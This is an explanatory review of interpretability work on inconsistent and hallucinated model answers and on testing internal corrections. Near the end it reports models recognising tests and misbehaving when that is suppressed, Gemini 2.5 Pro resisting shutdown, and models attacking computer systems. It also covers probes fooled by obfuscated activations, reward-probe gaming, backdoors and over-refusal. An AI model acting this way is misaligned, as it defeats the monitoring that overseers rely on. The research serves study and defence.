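| Selected components | 57.5 ± 5.1 | 89.9 ± 4.5 | 68.6 ± 4.5 | 53.2 / 0.80 | 74.4 / 0.77 |
| Selected features | 66.4 ± 3.4 | 90.1 ± 3.1 | 68.4 ± 4.4 | 64.4 / 0.78 | 75.2 / 0.83 |

Adjusting features worked best overall and raised accuracy most on yes/no questions and sports facts. On sports facts, however, accuracy rose by almost 14 points while similarity fell slightly, so the model did not become more consistent. The standard deviation can hide inconsistency, because two wordings that each score 70% give a deviation of zero even if the model fails on different questions each time.

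The tests on the first three tasks may also overstate the benefit of any change to the model. When the unchanged model gave different answers to six wordings of a question, the researchers kept one wording for each answer. If it got five wordings right and one wrong, the test includes one of each, so the model scores 50% on a question it usually gets right. A change that only reshuffled the model's answers could raise that score. A crude vector computed from a single example raised accuracy on yes/no questions by 9 points, though it lowered accuracy by 18 points on judging whether two sentences meant the same.

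### The order of the prompt

We have a much better explanation for one effect of order. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, which is about what the models scored with no passage.

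Ok and Lee ruled out two explanations. If the problem were unfamiliarity with prompts that put the passage last, examples in that format should have helped a lot, but five examples added only 3.1 points. The models could also repeat the options when prompted, so the problem wasn't a failure to retain them.

The remaining explanation is that attention heads copy only from the current and earlier positions. When the passage comes last, the model processes the options before it, so the options' representations contain no evidence from the passage and cannot be updated later. The last token can attend to both, but all the comparison must happen there. In older encoder models such as BERT, every position can attend to every other, and the order made almost no difference (0.02 points).

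| Prompt and intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, options' activations patched from a passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Blocking left the models well below the accuracy they reach when given no passage, so it must have disrupted something besides the flow of information. Patching is stronger evidence because it supplied only the missing representations and accuracy rose. However, it has no practical use because it requires a run with the better prompt. Repeating the options works slightly better than patching, and anyone can do it.

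Models can also favour an option because of its letter or its position in the list. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. D was always the last option, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the system preferred the letter or the position. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) separates the two preferences by moving each option together with its letter in one test and changing the letters in another.

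The position that models prefer varies. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models strongly favored options near the front of lists of up to 160, even when the researchers reversed the numbering. Attention patterns differed considerably across models and list lengths, so they would have been a poor guide to this bias.

*PageRecall* corrected for both kinds of preference from outside the model, by asking each question three times with the options in different positions and taking a majority vote. Accuracy on a development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but this gain came from only two changed answers.

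### Facts known in one language

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used largely the same features each time. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" ones made it give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. A third swap changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

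A fact stored in this shared form should be available in every language. But features near the start and end of the model are mostly specific to one language, and the shared features often have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The model could therefore activate the right concept and still fail to produce the French word for it.

On factual questions, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) identifies the late switch from shared concepts to a particular language as the main point where models become inconsistent. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found cases where the model formed the right answer internally in English but then gave a wrong one in the target language. In other cases it never formed the right English answer, and better translation could not fix those.

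In the small 2026 test of entity-recognition steering on Gemma 2 2B, the model's most likely location for the Eiffel Tower was Paris (47%) in English but Dubai (32%) in Arabic. When the tester added features from the Arabic Eiffel Tower prompt to a prompt about an invented tower, the probability of "Dubai" rose from 2.8% to as much as 7.5%. The features carried the wrong location as well as the signal that the name was familiar.

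The strength of the steering mattered more in Arabic. In English, adding the Michael Jordan features at double strength to a prompt about the unknown Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. In Arabic, adding them at normal strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but doubling them cut it to 5.2%. A correction tuned on English could therefore make answers worse in another language. The test covered only a handful of names. Removing the Jordan features from the English prompt also did about as much harm as removing the same number of random features, so they may not form a specific circuit.

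*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reports that models contradict themselves across languages more often on obscure information. It uses these contradictions to find where a model stores a fact, and argues that the facts involved depend on few components. That would make them relatively easy to repair, but what researchers learn from them may not apply to facts the model knows well in every language.

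### When the prompt contradicts memory

A model may also change its answer because a document in the prompt disagrees with what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when five models could answer from either the document or their training, they followed the document less often for better-known facts. Llama followed it 85% of the time for the least certain facts and 54% of the time for the most certain.

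Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored, the same attention head can favour either one, depending on how the prompt is written. Earlier research had divided these heads into "context heads", which favour the prompt, and "memory heads", which favour the stored fact. Switching off one group would settle the conflict if heads kept these roles. Li and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model questions about capitals, preceded by either one false sentence or a persuasive false paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads had opposite effects in the two cases. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points after the sentence and lowered it by 17 points after the paragraph.

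Combining useful changes could also undo some of their benefit. After the persuasive paragraph, the right answer had a probability of 3%. Intervening on the best single component raised this to 12%, the best three to 24%, and the best ten to only 14%. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. It first selects a few heads that help in every kind of conflict, using only four examples. During the first run it records those heads' outputs, and during the second it adds scaled copies of the recordings. The recordings come from a run that nobody has disturbed, so they don't depend on the other changes. These are the average scores on six sets of facts, counting only the true answer as correct:

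| Model and method | No false context | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, told to rely on memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma, heads adjusted in one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With JuICE, false context made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the heads using only questions about capitals, yet the method also worked for athletes' sports, book authors and company founders. This is the best evidence that an internal correction can improve consistency on questions it wasn't designed for. However, the questions were still short factual completions with the same kinds of false context, and the researchers used a validation set to choose how strongly to scale the heads.

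The experiment also relies on the model's memory being right. JuICE can favour the prompt instead, which raised Gemma's average on five other tests from 45.0% to 66.2%, but someone has to choose which source to favour. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that forcing a model to rely on either source can do harm, depending on the task. A model made to ignore false documents this way would probably also ignore documents that correct its outdated knowledge.

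### When a stated intention changes the answer

Users can change a model's answer without supplying new facts, for example by doubting a correct answer or hinting at the one they want. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, studied what happens when users say they intend harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each question.

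The model still seemed to represent the right answer. A feature that marks correct answers remained more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in 93% of cases. But in many cases the attention heads that select an answer were already attending to the wrong option, so the error did not come from a late layer reversing a correct choice.

Normally, a feature for needing an answer combined with the "correct answer" feature to make these heads attend to the right option. When the prompt included a harmful intention, two other features interfered. One responded to harmful phrases, and the other was usually active when the model refused a harmful request and offered an alternative. Together they lowered the heads' attention scores, leaving the two options with similar scores. This explains why accuracy fell to about chance. If the model had reliably identified the right answer and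 chosen the other one, accuracy would have been close to zero.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only where certain middle-layer heads read it gave the same result, which supports the attention-based explanation. The other half of the mechanism is less clear. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, but strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%.

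This isn't necessarily a failure or an inconsistency, because the developer may want the model to respond differently to someone who plans to hurt people, for example by refusing. Declining openly would serve the same purpose without stating a falsehood or misleading a user who had a harmless reason for writing an alarming sentence. The base model still scored 100% with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared after post-training, but the researchers don't know whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. Suppressing the feature would remove the false answers, but it might also remove refusals that the developer intended, because the feature also seems to contribute when the model declines to diagnose symptoms or write a fake invoice.

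Framing can also make a model withhold an answer for no protective reason. An Anthropic note on its Transformer Circuits Thread reports that role-playing as a child made Claude Haiku more likely to say "I don't know" to a question it could otherwise answer.

### Why some models ranked 9.11 above 9.8

In 2024, several chatbots answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. The research lab Transluce examined the error in Llama 3.1 8B and found active neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. The number 9.11 does come after 9.8 when read as a date or a verse. Switching off the Bible neurons corrected the answer.

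*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenisation instead. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and it may compare 11 with the 8 in 9.8. The two explanations are compatible, since both would make the model more likely to choose 9.11. Neither explains on its own why the same model sometimes gets the comparison right.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contradicted itself depending on the format of the prompt. It always answered wrongly when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always correctly when a plain question ended in "Answer:". Patching the attention output of layer 10 from the plain-format run into the "Q:" and "A:" run fixed the error, and the reverse patch caused it. Patching a whole layer produced gibberish.

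The 1,000 successful trials are narrower evidence than their number suggests, because Sandoval always took the most probable token, so repeating a prompt mostly repeats the same computation. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the patch fixed the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 but not that of 10.9 with 10.11. Sandoval also claims that any eight even-numbered heads in the layer are enough for the repair, while odd-numbered heads never work. I consider this unconfirmed, because a head's number is only a label and the paper elsewhere states that the repair needs all 32 heads.

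### Whether corrections work on other questions

Yang and colleagues report that their adjustment to selected components also improved results on tasks they hadn't designed it for. Together with JuICE's success outside capitals, this suggests that some corrections carry over, but other results give reason to test each one.

An internal direction can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found directions in five models that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 99.97%. When the researchers reworded the questions, AUROC fell to between 52% and 59%, barely better than guessing. Someone who tested only the original wording would have thought the directions represented honesty in general.

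*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly found that circuits made of neurons differed not only between tasks but also between inputs for the same task. If a model uses different neurons for two rewordings of a question, that alone doesn't explain why it answered them differently, because the neurons might differ just as much between two rewordings that get the same answer.

Even a correction that works on new questions may not do what researchers think. In Qwen3 0.6B, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found small groups of neurons that affected the model's answers about capitals, and the effect carried over to rewordings and other questions. But when the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with values from a different question, almost nothing changed. The model apparently needed these neurons to answer, but they held no information about the particular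 capital. A study of contradictions can run the same test by patching in values from an unrelated question and checking whether this changes the answer as much as values from the reworded question do.

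## Applying a correction and measuring whether it helps

The table lists the usual corrections to try when an investigator has traced a run of wrong answers to a suspected neuron, head or direction. Scaling and steering change activations while the model runs, whereas editing and training change its weights.

| Correction | Operation | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scale a neuron | Replace its activation $a_k$ with $\alpha a_k$ | Other neurons carry the same signal |
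| Add a steering vector | Replace the residual stream $x$ with $x+\alpha d$ | A different strength can have an unrelated effect |
| Edit weights | Replace a matrix $W$ with $W+d\,s^{\top}$ | The old knowledge can survive and reappear |
| Train on an internal signal | Reward text that a probe rates highly | The model may learn to please the probe |

### Changing activations

Multiplying a neuron's activation $a_k$ by a factor $\alpha$ changes the residual stream by $(\alpha-1)\,a_k v_k$, where $v_k$ is the neuron's output vector. If the activation is 3 and the factor is 0, the stream loses $3v_k$. If the neuron is inactive, the stream doesn't change, so the correction mostly leaves unrelated prompts unaffected. But this kind of correction has a poor record. Switching off the neurons that predict hallucination barely changed how often models gave false answers, and two arithmetic repairs in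 Llama required opposite changes to multiplication features.

Steering is blunter because it adds the same vector at every chosen token, whether or not the prompt has the problem. Researchers often compute the vector by averaging activations over texts that show the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over texts that don't. They can also use a single neuron's output vector. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons by what makes them fire and what they output. These neurons' vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did, without labelled examples. Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic reported in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour, which may help researchers choose which feature to use.

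Steering usually relies on the assumption that a direction represents a concept and that adding more of the direction produces more of the concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a counterexample, a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task.

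Gradient descent found these vectors for this purpose, so they don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this badly. Hewitt replies that averaged activations are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while keeping the text fluent. Either way, a correction tested at strength 2 needs another test before it is used at strength 4, and two corrections that each work alone need to be tested together.

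### Editing weights

A weight edit is closer to steering than it looks. Multiply an edited matrix by its input and the result is

$$(W+d\,s^{\top})\,x = Wx + (s\cdot x)\,d$$

The edited layer adds the vector $d$ to its original output, scaled by $s\cdot x$, which measures how well the input $x$ matches $s$. If $s\cdot x$ is 1 for "The Space Needle" and 0 for every other subject, the edit affects only the Space Needle.

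Meng and colleagues used this idea in ROME, the editing method that accompanied their causal tracing. If $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token and $v^*$ is an output that leads to the new answer, ROME sets $d=v^*-Wk$ and chooses $s$ so that $s\cdot k=1$. The layer's output for that subject is then exactly $v^*$. The choice of $s$ also keeps the effect on typical other inputs small, but can't eliminate the effect on all of them.

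People easily mistake one operation for the other, as a more recent case shows. In a widely read blog post, researchers described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the maths of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, by writing a program that changed its MLP weights, and they presented this as a new kind of programming. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The prompt given to Astra included a warning that Qwen might get stuck repeating itself, but no instructions for fixing this. Astra confirmed the problem by reading Qwen's solutions, then built the direction from short invented texts with and without repetition. Training the vector $s$ improved the result further.

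### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose to edit middle MLP layers based on causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing helps identify which layers to edit, mainly using GPT-J. They ran causal tracing on each fact, edited the fact at various layers and checked whether the edit had worked. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the tracing results were almost no help in choosing it. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

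Editing a layer can override an old fact even if that layer played no part in recalling it. Causal tracing finds activations that can restore the model's answer after its input has been corrupted, whereas an edit only has to produce output that later layers will use.

Changing a model's behaviour with an edit at one location is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there, unless edits elsewhere fail. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) report a case in which the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model.

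*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that localisation can help with editing. It compared editing components selected for preserving the output, using methods such as causal tracing, with editing components that earlier work had identified as looking facts up. Edits confined to the lookup components held up better when the question format changed and were harder to undo by retraining the model on the old fact. So knowing what a component does can help, even if a high patching score alone doesn't.

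Formats and retraining matter because an edit can hide a fact without removing it. Shone and Dunlap studied public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. The retrained models scored lower on questions about that knowledge, but most of the methods appeared to suppress it through something resembling a backdoor, a response triggered by certain inputs. Similarly, a model edited to correct a false belief may give the new answer to the tested question but the old one when the question is reworded. Facts are also spread over many neurons, so the old answer can survive in many places.

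### Rewarding a model with its own hallucination signal

Yu and colleagues' targeted fine-tuning needed the right answer to every training question. For long answers, that means checking dozens of claims, which is too slow and expensive to do throughout reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly produces text and learns from a score. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to check the claims instead. The work, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses Google's Gemma 3 12B.

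1. Gemma answers factual questions at length. The set has about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, picks out each checkable claim and labels it as supported or hallucinated.
3. One probe learns to find the claims from Gemma's activations, and a second learns to predict which are false.
4. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
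5. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the retractions and corrections.
6. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses with high scores.

The reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic. Without those ratings, a meaningless response that happened to score highly on the probe could get the maximum reward.

Using the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma:

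| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Gemma makes fewer false claims after training | 10% |
| Later claims improve when corrections appear earlier in the same answer | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections resolve individual claims | 13% |

Only the first row measures improvement in the model itself. The rest depends on running the probes while the model answers. At each flagged claim, the system samples 32 responses and uses the probes to choose one. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account, puts the effect of earlier corrections on later claims at 24.9% for the original Gemma and 35% after training. Without corrections in its running text, the trained model achieved a 31% reduction overall, about the same as the original Gemma with them.

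In the main setup, the probes detected 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations the probes detected, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%. It therefore corrected or properly retracted about a third of all its false claims.

Prasad and colleagues checked in several ways whether the gain was real. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vague. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. In blind comparisons, Gemini picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, close to a tie. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text degenerate.

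The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final test. If it mislabels a true claim as false, the probes can learn the same mistake and score well for it. The researchers audited labels by hand, which helps, but a different grader would give better evidence.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Reward Signal for RL* applied a similar idea to reasoning. It scored each token with 20 sparse autoencoder features, ten more active on correct maths solutions and ten on incorrect ones, and combined this with an ordinary reward for the right final answer. Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64% to 83%. Scoring whole solutions with the same features reached 76%, so feedback at each token seems to help. The 19-point gain includes the effect of the ordinary reward, so isolating the features' effect would require a run with the same settings but no features.

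### Training can spoil the monitor

A probe is useful as a monitor because the model has not been trained to score well on it. If the probe's score becomes a reward, the model could learn to get a truthful score while stating the same falsehoods. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that probes can be fooled. By optimising inputs against a probe that detected harmful requests, they could often cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied 90% of the time.

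Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma so that the model being trained couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. The frozen copy reads the trained model's text, so the trained model could still learn wording that the probes score incorrectly. That doesn't seem to have happened much, because Gemini's grades also improved during training.

The reward probes also remained usable after training. When Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's activations to choose among 32 responses, the share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same as when they ran the probes on the frozen copy. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one training run of 360 steps, and they accept that further optimisation might change it. The two probes that find and flag false claims differ from the reward probes because training never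 rewarded the model for changing their scores. A cautious developer would keep at least one such probe out of training and periodically compare its results with outside fact-checks.

### Scoring a correction

A reduction in hallucinations doesn't say what the reduction cost. Take an invented correction, tested on 1,000 questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 540 |
| Wrong | 300 | 150 |
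| Abstained | 100 | 310 |
| Errors among answered questions | 300/900 = 33.3% | 150/690 = 21.7% |
| Right answers among all questions | 60% | 54% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 300/400 = 75% | 150/460 = 32.6% |

All three percentages are accurate, so a developer could advertise that the correction cuts the hallucination rate by more than half, while a critic could say that it lowers accuracy by six points. The last row uses Artificial Analysis's definition, which makes the correction look best here.

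Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$, then the totals are $600-300c$ before and $540-150c$ after. The correction comes out ahead when

$$540-150c > 600-300c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > 0.4$$

Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a penalty of 0.4 for a wrong answer means the model should answer only when it is more than about 29% confident. For medical or legal questions, almost anyone would set a higher penalty and accept the correction. On a quiz that doesn't penalize wrong guesses, the correction makes the model perform worse.

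The totals also hide what happened to individual questions. This breakdown fits the same figures:

| Before | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (600) | 530 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong (300) | 10 | 135 | 155 |
| Abstained (100) | 0 | 5 | 95 |

The correction fixed only 10 of the 300 wrong answers and lost 70 right ones. It mostly taught the model to decline to answer, so it would be false to say it repaired recall.

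Recording each question separately also makes the result more precise. The net loss of 60 right answers has a 95% margin of about 17, so the true loss on questions like these is probably between 4 and 8 points. On a 100-question test with the same proportions, the range would be about 1 to 11 points. Many of the neuron experiments use roughly 100 questions, which is one reason to distrust small improvements in them.

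The fairest comparison is with a simple method that declines equally often. Declining 210 of the answered questions at random would remove 140 right answers and 70 wrong ones, leaving the error rate at 33.3%. The hypothetical correction does better. But if a plain confidence threshold also left 690 questions answered and got 560 of them right, it would beat the correction at the same level of abstention, without any diagnosis of the model's internals.

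### Controls

As a control, researchers should repeat a correction on random components, preferably several sets, that match the originals in number, layer and size of change. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from a probe worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. A steering vector meant to correct wrong answers has the same problem if it requires the right answer in advance.

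The test also needs kinds of questions that weren't used to choose the component or the correction's strength. Rewordings of the training questions are a weaker test. Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors did little better than guessing on unfamiliar kinds of questions, so a correction that relies on such a detector could easily fail outside its test set.

Benchmarks can miss damage to a model's general ability. Harabor and colleagues warn that a steered model may still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test after it has stopped writing coherently. In the Goodfire study, most benchmark scores changed by a point or less after training, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. But in the researchers' setup, the unmodified Gemma scored only 23.3 on a maths test where its published score is 83.8. Since the setup greatly understated the original model's maths ability, it may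 also have missed damage caused by training.

Over-refusal needs a separate test of ordinary questions that the unmodified model answers correctly, including some about obscure people and some that only sound dangerous. Raising Gemma 2's "unknown entity" feature made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. On a test containing only unknown names, the same change would have looked like a complete success.

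### Methods that need no circuit

The most direct comparisons concern detection. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). The team had expected a classifier built on a few readable sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Plain probes on the activations were better at spotting harmful intent. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at making models forget knowledge.

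Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 results for neurons are slightly more favourable. The neurons they selected mostly beat simple keyword or similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore attractive when a problem is new and has no labels yet. With a few thousand labelled answers, a probe is probably the better detector. Both comparisons concern harmful text, and the same ranking may not hold for invented facts.

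Asking the model to judge its own corrections is simpler still. Prasad and colleagues tested this by having Gemma rate its corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates per flagged claim, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's ratings. The activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from the ratings. This result clearly favors reading the model's internals, but using the probes did not require knowing which circuit produced the error.

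Agreement across samples requires neither internals nor labels. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed

$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. If every answer means the same thing, $H$ is 0. Over 30 combinations of model and task, this gave an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignores meaning. It multiplies the cost of each answer, and it can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. A probe can in principle catch some of those.

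Developers can also train a model to abstain without locating any neurons or circuits. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) checks which training questions the model already gets right, then fine-tunes it to express doubt on the others. The model also learned to do this on tasks outside the training set. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues) has the model explore the limits of its knowledge and trains it on detailed feedback about its answers. This resembles Goodfire's method but uses a different source of feedback, so comparing the two on the same model would show how much the probes add besides lower cost.

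Retrieval, which gives the model documents to answer from, is the only method here that can supply a fact the model never learned. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial legal research tools built on retrieval did better than GPT-4 alone but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. An internal correction might help when the model has the document but ignores it. On the opposite problem, JuICE, which adjusts attention heads, was far better than an instruction at getting Gemma to ignore false context.

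These figures come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A sensible order would be to try prompt changes, retrieval, sampling and a probe first, and to trace a circuit if those fail or if someone needs to know why the error happens.

### Where the effort should go

DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends a similar order. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

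The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstruct activations, but in hindsight could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned much more from testing them on actual tasks. Nanda and colleagues still rate sparse autoencoders highly for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as the features for known and unknown entities. They think building a dataset for the purpose is better when researchers already know what they want to study. They also think the entity work was more valuable for showing that sparse autoencoders can discover things than for what it revealed about hallucination.

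In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector. DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down during a task. They read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

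Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey, who announced the change in December 2026, expects that reading what models write will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to explain specific incidents, including attacks by its models on real computer systems, and the explanation often depends on what the model was representing when it acted. DeepMind's approach of reading the written reasoning first would be less useful in those cases.

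The two teams also use tests differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's group follows its curiosity about a behaviour until it understands it, and uses objective tasks mainly to validate the result at the end. DeepMind's team wants most researchers to choose the task early, and suggests stopping to check for progress after about two weeks.

People who favour full understanding think this gives up too soon. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement argued that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries by predicting their practical effects, and asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin under such a rule. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that methods without access to internals avoid, so if both compete on the same metric, only research that improves the metric will survive, whether or not it explains anything.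 Cammarata disagrees that the effort to understand networks fully has stalled. He argues that researchers mistook readable networks for tangled ones, and can now do "rapid normal science on the network itself", with AI agents running experiments at a scale that people never could.

Nanda and colleagues concede part of this. They agree that some researchers should pursue undirected science, but disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They think too many already pursue it, because researchers find it the most appealing work. They would also welcome a complicated method from the ambitious programme if it verifiably beat simpler ones on a task that matters.
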